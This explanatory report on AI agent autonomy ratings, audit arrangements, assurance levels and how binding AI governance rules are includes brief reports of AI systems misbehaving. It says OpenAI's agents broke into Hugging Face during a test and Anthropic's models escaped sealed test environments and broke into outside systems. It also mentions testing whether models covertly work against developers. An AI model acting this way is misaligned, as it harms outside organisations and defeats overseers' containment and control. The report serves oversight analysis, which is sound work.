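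The company could therefore have let the agent work at A4, but it chose A3 because a badly chosen refill job can corrupt data that other systems depend on. At A3, a person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. Zheng and colleagues say the same agent could also run at A2, recommending repairs for employees to carry out. Its capability would be C4 at either level, so a single number for both capability and autonomy could not show that the company had chosen to limit the agent's autonomy.

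Rating an agent's capability and permission separately is particularly useful when a supplier upgrades the underlying model. The agent may become more capable overnight, but its permission stays the same until somebody decides to change it. Separate ratings also make it easier to lower an agent's permission level after an incident without implying that it has become less capable.

On the permission scale, A3 requires that a person approve an action, that the agent be able to reverse it, or that the company have some way to limit the damage. An agent that waits for approval and one that acts first can therefore both be A3, although the first has a human in the loop and the second may not. Two departments could both report A3 while running very different checks.

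The ceiling is also questionable. Zheng and colleagues write that a company may give a less capable system more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table limits a C1 system to A1. A simple pattern detector that blocks suspicious card payments might be only C1, yet it is useful because it acts without waiting for someone to call it. Low capability can be a reason to allow more autonomy if it makes the system's behaviour easy to predict.

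They want different reviewers to give similar systems the same rating, but they report no measure of agreement between reviewers. They plan to study how the ratings vary. So far, their two examples show only that the distinction is workable inside one company, which already had trained risk advisers and an established review process.

### How organisations use levels

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and updated it in May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four dimensions: assessing and bounding risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls, and enabling end users to act responsibly. Any organisation that deploys agents would have to address all four, whatever its agents' level of autonomy.

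Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) explains that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. According to Computer Weekly, the Authority also warned of automation bias, in which people may trust an agent too much because it has performed reliably in the past. This could make approvers less likely to catch its mistakes.

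In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a more specific proposal developed with financial institutions and technology companies. The framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), covers agents that can take actions such as making payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that SAFR addresses what an agent has authority to do, how to assess each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and what records to keep. SAFR is not regulatory guidance and doesn't set out what MAS expects of the firms it supervises.

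Suppose a bank's agent proposes to pay S$40,000 to an account it has never used. Software would compare the payment with the limits the bank had set, then allow it, block it or send it to a member of staff. Software does the checking because agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene in practice, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) notes. People then exercise most of their judgment when they write the limits, which Baum and Laux would call anticipatory oversight.

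Cost is another reason to choose carefully which actions need human oversight. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate for a bank's customer-service agent in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter to the Singapore newspaper The Business Times. Human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the agent's variable running costs, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for the AI model's processing of text. MongoDB sells software to businesses, and an estimate for one agent is weak evidence about others. But Pan also sensibly suggests that banks record how often each human check catches a serious problem or changes what the agent does.

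Anthropic uses autonomy levels to track how much of its own AI research and development its models do. In its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work. "Leads" corresponds to level AL4, at which Claude still works under human supervision. The figure doesn't show whether the supervisors approve each step or only review the results.

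Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a serious weakness in a measure of how much those models contribute. A model might overrate work by a similar model, or rate a project by how confidently someone had described it. Anthropic could test for this by asking people to rate a random sample of the work without seeing the models' ratings. The index is still meant to measure something more useful than the share of code that Claude writes, which The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June. Claude could write most of the code while people make all the important decisions, and the same article describes human code review as the new bottleneck.

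### One agent with several permissions

Most of these scales give an agent one level, but the bank's agent would sensibly have different permissions for different actions. The consultancy Gartner offers four levels that can help to show the problem, as IT-Online (2026) describes them. An agent may *observe* (read data), *advise* (draft or recommend), *act with approval* or *act autonomously*. An invented set of permissions for the loan agent might look like this:

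| Action | What the bank allows | Gartner level |
|---|---|---|
| Read an applicant's file | The agent does it freely | 1: Observe |
| Draft a refusal | The agent drafts, and a clerk decides | 2: Advise |
| Email an applicant to ask for a payslip | The agent does it freely | 4: Act autonomously |
| Pay out a loan | The agent pays once a clerk approves | 3: Act with approval |
| Delete a customer's record | The agent may not do it | None |

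Rating the whole agent level 4 would be right for the emails but would wrongly suggest that it can also pay out loans by itself. Rating it level 3, because payments are the riskiest action, would hide the fact that nobody checks the emails. An average would be worse than either because it would describe none of the actions.

The levels also combine what the agent can access with whether it needs permission. Nobody approves each file the agent reads, so reading involves people no more than sending the emails does. Gartner still puts reading at the lowest level because an agent that can only read can do less damage. That is reasonable as a ranking of risk, but it means level 1 does not imply more human involvement than level 3.

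The simplest solution is to give each action its own level, as with cars, where each feature has its own level. "Level 3 for payments, level 4 for document requests" is longer than "level 4", but a clerk can act on it and an auditor can check it against the agent's logs. The bank may need to divide actions further, such as by letting the agent refund a S$10 fee but not pay out a S$10,000 loan. It would also have to keep the list of levels up to date. When Pan asked an executive at a global bank whether an agent's permissions could adjust immediately to new circumstances, the executive called it a difficult question that needed more analysis.

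Even a complete list would miss harm from combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing its contents. The bank would also need rules about sequences, such as barring the agent from emailing anyone outside the bank about one customer after opening another customer's file. It would need to be especially careful about letting the agent run code, because an agent with no permission to delete records could still delete them if it can run any program on the customer database.

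## Who checks the organisation: internal review, outside audit and assurance levels

The permissions the bank sets for its loan agent protect customers only if somebody checks that the permissions are sensible and that the agent keeps to them. The engineers who wrote the permissions, the bank's own auditors or an outside firm could do this. Each has a different relationship to the bank, and so a different incentive to report a problem or play it down.

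### Checkers inside the organisation

Many large companies divide internal checking among three groups, an arrangement called the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) extends it to AI companies. At the bank, the three groups would be:

- *Operating teams*, who run the loan agent and check their own work from day to day.
- *Risk and compliance staff*, who set limits for the operating teams and monitor whether they respect them. For example, they might decide which payments need a clerk's approval.
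- *Internal auditors*, who examine whether the other two groups are doing their jobs, and who report to the board instead of to the managers they examine.

A person's place in the model depends on what they do and whom they report to. If a compliance officer writes the agent's permissions, somebody else has to review them. Safety teams at AI companies can be hard to place because the same team may train an AI model to refuse dangerous requests, which is operating work, and decide whether it is safe enough to release, which belongs to risk and compliance.

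Internal auditors can usually see more than outsiders can, but they work for the company. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) warns that they are at greater risk of colluding with the people they examine. Managers may also ignore findings that threaten the business if no outsider holds them to account.

### Checkers outside the organisation

In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone else with an interest in the organisation examines it. In a third-party audit, an independent body does. If a bank's internal auditors inspect the firm that sold it credit-scoring software, they carry out a second-party audit, although the same people do first-party audits at the bank.

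These are the usual arrangements for hiring and dismissing each kind of checker:

| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays it | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating team | Management | The company | Management |
| Risk and compliance | Management, sometimes with the board | The company | Management, sometimes with the board |
| Internal audit | The board or its audit committee | The company | The board or its audit committee |
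| Customer's auditor | The customer | Usually the customer | The customer |
| Hired outside auditor | The company | The company | The company |
| Regulator | The government | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The government |

An outside auditor hired by a company counts as a third party because it belongs to neither the company nor its customers. But the company chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it, so in these respects the auditor is more like the company's own staff than like a regulator.

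### What auditors examine

*Auditing large language models* also divides audits by their object. Suppose an AI company trains a language model and the bank builds its loan agent on it:

- A *governance audit* examines the AI company, including its quality management, its incentives and who is responsible for what.
- A *model audit* examines the language model before customers build on it, including its training data, test results and limitations.
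- An *application audit* examines the loan agent, including whether it complies with lending law.

Mökander and his co-authors want audits of the AI company, its model and the applications built on it, because the company can't foresee every use of its model and a bank that uses the model can't correct its training data. They would check applications partly through compliance audits, which test whether a system follows fixed rules. For the company and its model they recommend risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong, because there were few agreed rules for language models in 2023.

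An auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the company as a whole. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways to make it. An auditor may test a company's best-known model while employees use a riskier one internally. The company may give the model a new tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Finally, a company may put strong safeguards on its public service but leave the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) easy to steal, which could let a thief run the model without those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses its computing hardware, because unexplained use could point to a model that the auditors don't know about.

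### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | That the system does something harmful under the tested conditions | That it never does so, or why |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | More about how close the system came to a harmful answer | How the whole model works |
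| White-box | The weights and internal activity, with the ability to retrain the model | How the model withstands stronger attacks, and whether retraining brings out hidden abilities | Whether employees followed the company's procedures |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training records, internal test results and other documents | Whether the development process matches the company's claims | Whether the records are complete |

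Black-box access is better for finding a problem than for ruling one out. Suppose an auditor sends a system 3,000 queries, drawn at random from its normal use, and gets no harmful answers. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 per cent. A service that answers a million queries a day could still give nearly 1,000 harmful answers a day. The estimate also doesn't apply to attackers, who choose their queries to cause harm.

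*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nevertheless treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because it gives concrete evidence of how the system will behave in practice. Company policies can't provide that evidence. But it applies to the bank's customers only if the bank uses the version the auditor tested.

Definitions of white-box access vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes source code and the training procedure, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classes code and training methods separately, as "outside-the-box" access. A contract that promises a "white-box audit" should therefore list what the auditor will receive. *Black-Box Access* also argues that interpreting an audit's results properly requires knowing the auditor's access and methods.

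Access is of limited use without enough time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the incident and spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

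### The AI Assurance Levels

Assurance levels rank audits by how much confidence they justify. Brundage and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best available. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Access and methods | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can't rule out |
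|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with and without safety filters; some internal documents and interviews | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Undisclosed systems, abilities that are hard to bring out, deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2: moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the internals of key systems; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
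| AAL-3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model; authority to examine any system or decision; automated monitoring | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring system or hardware, collusion |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

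An assurance level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The largest change is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and negligence but mostly assume that the company isn't deceiving them, while auditors at AAL-3 should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where even a small chance of deception is intolerable, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

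In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best current practice at AAL-1. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, and noted that most evaluators had only the access ordinary users have. They thought AAL-2 could become feasible by mid-2026 with enough investment. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though they were unsure of both dates. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

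The scale combines time, access, methods and independence, so an audit can match different levels in different respects. For example, METR's review of Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed employees and saw results from unreleased models. But the review examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models, not the company's safety practices as a whole. METR estimated that the pace was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

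Readers can't verify that estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and argued that the details could help other companies speed up. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean the public gets less assurance from the review than METR does. An assurance level describes only the auditor's confidence, so it should come with a statement of what the company withheld from publication.

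### Four arrangements compared

Four arrangements of 2026 use outside auditors in different ways:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main object | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The AI company | The AI company for some; others use their own funds | Models, safeguards and some company practices | No outside body yet |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, in the ordinary case | Compliance with the developer's safety framework | State officials receive the reports |
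| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whoever commissions the audit | Usually the company under audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | A state agency |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The company | The company | The company's system for managing AI | An accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited |

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who would watch models during training, follow the company's decisions and speak directly to employees. They would work alongside the operating teams but for a different employer,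 so they wouldn't belong to any of the three lines.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't meet.

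METR has a stronger claim to independence, because it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. McCandlish said that METR's November report on the pace of development came from separate work that had started well before this programme.

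On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).
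- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help fix unwanted behaviour.

Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a specialist contractor's than an auditor's.

The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, but Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, and will choose which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which might deter employees from reporting problems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI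 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to interview more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not fulfil Altman's commitment. He is right on the announced terms, since ordinary employees don't need permission to talk to their colleagues. Four months would be long enough for AAL-2, but moderate confidence in conclusions about the whole company would be hard to justify if OpenAI chooses whom the assessors interview.

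Control over publication matters as much as access. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. A right to approve reports is more worrying than redaction because the company could block the conclusions as well as the confidential details.

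### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the audits apply to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

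The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own published safety framework, so this is mainly a governance and compliance audit. The law lists what the framework must cover, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer sets the thresholds. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a developer complied with its framework even if the framework was weak.

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a different objection from TechNet, a technology industry group, whose representative argued that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Legislators amended the bill to clarify auditors' qualifications and what an audit should include, which addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. But two qualified auditors could still disagree about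 whether a safeguard is adequate, just as two regulators could disagree about what counts as "effective" human oversight.

Lawyers' summaries differ on how much of the reports state officials will see. Hunton says developers must publish summarised and redacted reports and send them to state officials. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* instead describes redacted summaries for the public and full reports for the state. An official with the full report could judge whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a failure.

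### Rules for auditors in California

California regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with a state agency from 2029 if they assess whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations". Someone who only tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks would probably not need to register, unless the test was part of an assessment of legal compliance.

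Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes strict independence rules. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work, have an interest likely to impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors* describes a rule that bars a company from hiring its auditor for 12 months after an audit. Without this rule, an auditor who hopes for a job may go easy on a future employer.

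Companies also have a reason to buy an audit, because it can help reduce their legal liability for harm. This makes the independence rules more important, since a lenient auditor could save a client money in court.

Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether California should require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems, and whether it should define what counts as an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

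### ISO/IEC 42001 certification

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, specifies how an organisation should manage its AI systems, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting problems. A certifier reviews the organisation's documents, then interviews employees and samples records to see whether the organisation follows those documents. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. National accreditation bodies check certifiers, and since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. None of the other three arrangements has such an established way to check its auditors.

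This is a governance audit, and it doesn't require access to a model's internals or set a minimum safety score. The organisation also chooses which activities the certificate covers. The software firm that sold the bank its credit scorer might have had only its chatbot business certified, so the bank should check the certificate's scope.

Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Its models later escaped from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off and broke into outside organisations' systems. A customer therefore shouldn't treat the certificate as evidence that the company's models are safely contained. The certifier didn't necessarily make a mistake, because an organisation can have the required procedures and still build a faulty test environment.

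### Can a paid auditor be independent?

An auditor who depends on a client has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. A fee that doesn't depend on the audit's result helps, but it isn't enough if the auditor hopes for another contract.

Milad Pira, an assistant professor at California State University, Bakersfield, told KERO that an auditor's independence depends on "whether the auditor can tell the truth without consequences", not on who pays. METR's situation partly supports this. METR takes no fees, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and could stop doing so after a critical report. Ending payments therefore wouldn't make an evaluator fully independent. But losing payment is also a consequence that an auditor has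 to worry about, so fees still matter under Pira's test.

The best evidence comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three other economists, describes a two-year experiment with these audits. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Emissions are also much easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI company.

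Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce conflicts of interest in AI auditing. Insurers could pay the auditors, because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. Regulators could pay them from a common fund, or the industry could pay through a levy. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They also recommend disclosing financial ties, standardising contracts and creating a body to audit the auditors.

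Another remedy, common in other industries, is to limit any one client to 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's income. This would be difficult to apply to AI. An auditor that earned all its income equally from six frontier developers would get almost 17 per cent from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher. Reuters reports that the parties have discussed stopping evaluators from working at two AI companies at once, to protect trade secrets. That would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company, in a field with only a few hundred full-time specialists.

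If a central fund paid the auditor, the company would still choose the auditor and control its access. The Gujarat design is more promising because someone other than the factory also chose the auditor. For AI companies, a regulator or independent body would have to both assign the auditor and guarantee its access. Illinois has made the audit compulsory but lets developers choose the auditor, so a strict auditor could still lose the next year's contract to a lenient one.

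## How binding the rules are: from ad hoc practice to enforceable law

Illinois will make large AI developers hire an auditor, while California only sets rules for the auditors that companies choose to hire. People often rank such rules on a ladder by how binding they are. For a bank that uses an AI agent to process loans, the rungs would be:

1. *Ad hoc practice*: an engineer looks through the agent's refusals when a customer complains. The bank has no written rule.
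2. *Written company policy*: the bank's own rules require a clerk to approve every refusal. The bank can change them.
3. *Industry code*: a banking association writes the rule and its members promise to follow it.
4. *Co-regulation*: banks help to draft the rule, and a regulator approves it and connects it to their legal duties.
5. *Statute*: the legislature requires the approval, and a regulator or court can punish a bank that skips it.

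Rungs 2 and 3 are usually soft law, meaning written commitments or guidance that no court or regulator can enforce directly. The ladder mostly ranks rules by who wrote them, which doesn't always match how binding they are. For example, a statute may require only "appropriate" oversight, which leaves the bank to decide what to do, while a company policy may become enforceable if the bank promises in a contract to follow it.

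### Maturity models and the bottom rung

"Ad hoc" also usually describes the lowest stage in a maturity model, a scale for how well an organisation has developed some ability. Companies have used these models since the 1980s, for example to improve how they write software. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents a maturity model based on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This voluntary framework recommends practices under four headings: *map* (learn about the risks), *measure*, *manage* and *govern* (organise the work across the company).

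Assessors work through up to 60 statements in nine topics, such as whether the company regularly evaluates and documents bias. They skip any that don't apply yet, like those on monitoring a system the company hasn't released. They score the rest from 1 to 5 and cite evidence for each score, which depends on three ratings:

- *Coverage*: how many of the recommended activities the company carries out.
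- *Robustness*: whether the work is regular, systematic, well funded, adaptable and done by trained people across the company.
- *Input diversity*: whether many kinds of people, inside and outside the company, contribute to it.

A low rating is worth one point, a medium rating two and a high rating three. A total of three points gives a score of 1, four or five gives 2, six or seven gives 3, eight gives 4, and nine gives 5.

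Suppose the bank assesses how it measures risk. It tests the loan agent for bias and security but not for privacy, so coverage is medium. Trained staff run the tests every month under a company-wide policy, so robustness is high. The bank asks only its own engineers what to test, so input diversity is low. These ratings add up to six points, which gives a score of 3. If the bank also consulted some customers, it would have seven points but still score 3.

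"Ad hoc" describes the lowest of the four tiers that NIST uses for privacy and cybersecurity, and Dotan and colleagues derived their robustness rating from those tiers. A company that handled everything ad hoc would presumably rate low on robustness, but it could still score 3 if its other two ratings were high, so "ad hoc" does not mean a score of 1 in this model.

The model is useful for detecting policies that nobody carries out. A company that scores high for *govern* and low for everything else may have written rules without following them. An earlier study by Dotan and others suggests that this is common. In 2022, 76 per cent of large companies reported ethics commitments, ethics staff or similar activity, but only 9 per cent reported documenting their data and models, and 2 per cent reported logging incidents. Some companies may do this work without reporting it, but the gap is large.

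An organization can also have ethics processes without making them formal policy. One start-up told the researchers that it was in this position and worried about losing credit for it. Its practice could be better than that of a bank one level higher on the scale.

Dotan and colleagues expect different assessors to give very different scores under the current guidelines, and they regard some subjectivity as desirable. That subjectivity is reasonable for a company that wants to improve, but a regulator could not use such scores to compare two banks. The model also measures what a company does to manage risk, not whether its systems are fair or safe. It doesn't measure how binding the rules are either, because a bank can score anywhere from 1 to 5 on a piece of work whether or not the law requires it.

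### Obligation, precision and delegation

Political scientists and lawyers who study treaties have a better way to describe how binding a rule is. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, separate three dimensions:

- *Obligation*: whether the rule legally binds the people or organisations it addresses.
- *Precision*: whether it defines unambiguously what they must do.
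- *Delegation*: whether third parties, such as courts, have authority to interpret and apply it, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and precise, but it gives third parties almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an agreement on security and human rights in Europe, is fairly precise but explicitly not binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is binding but vague.

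Abbott and colleagues rate each dimension as high or low, which gives eight combinations. They list these roughly from most to least legalised, giving obligation the most weight and precision the least, but warn against treating the list as a strict ranking. Combining three dimensions into one ranking requires agreed weights. Without them, it is unclear whether a precise agreement that binds nobody is more like law than a vague one run by a weak agency.

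The dimensions also leave out a rule's content and whether anyone obeys it. For example, if drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour, a sign saying "drive slowly" might slow them down more than a precise limit of 55. Abbott and colleagues, who give this example, excluded compliance because otherwise nobody could use the scheme to test whether binding rules work better.

The scheme was designed mainly for agreements between states, but it also works for AI companies if "third party" means someone the company doesn't control. The ratings below apply the scheme to five instruments as they stood at the end of November 2026.

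| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Low | High for procedures, low for safety | Low |
| White House accord | Low | Low | Low |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Low by itself, with legal consequences | High | Moderate |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | High | Moderate | High |
| New York's RAISE Act | High from January 2027 | High for reporting, low for safety | High |

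### Anthropic's policy and the pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 to explain how it would manage catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI governance.)

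Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that general pledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version found, took effect on 8 July and explains the change. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry.

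Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delay, but only in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless competitor.

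Lawyers would call these contingent obligations. Abbott and colleagues describe a similar device in the UN climate convention, which requires countries to limit emissions after considering their own priorities and circumstances. The change hardly affects Anthropic's rating for obligation, because the earlier pledge was also voluntary and no court could have ordered the company to pause. This is a serious limitation of the three dimensions. They measure whether someone can enforce a promise, so the ratings barely change when the most important promise is removed.

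Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed in precision. Earlier versions listed specific controls for each "AI Safety Level", while version 3.4 calls for a "strong argument" because Anthropic found the lists too rigid. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. The policy's procedures are more exact, such as the requirement that the company share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees.

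Some of its goals are precise too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for defeating its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or exceed the combined efforts of outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for finding weaknesses. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, ahead of the 1 January 2027 target. It set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the goal has high precision but low obligation and low delegation, like the Helsinki Final Act.

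Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives outsiders some role. Anthropic must commission an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and their comments are public. About once a year, Anthropic must also have a third party check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. But no reviewer can overrule the company, and its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

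Anthropic also decides whether a model is highly capable. One test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR's November estimate that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled is close to this threshold, so the decision depends heavily on who interprets the estimate. METR may also have used a different baseline. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Techkoll's article is an AI-written summary, so it is weak evidence of what changed.

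A company can also do more than its policy requires. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to strengthen safety and security, and said that no incident had prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both reports could be true, but they describe different measures, because a company can train a model without releasing it.

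Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. That freedom is valuable, but it lets the company decide when a pause ends.

Breaking Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break California law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but Anthropic addresses laws like SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the compliance framework, which the state can enforce, is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

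### The White House accord

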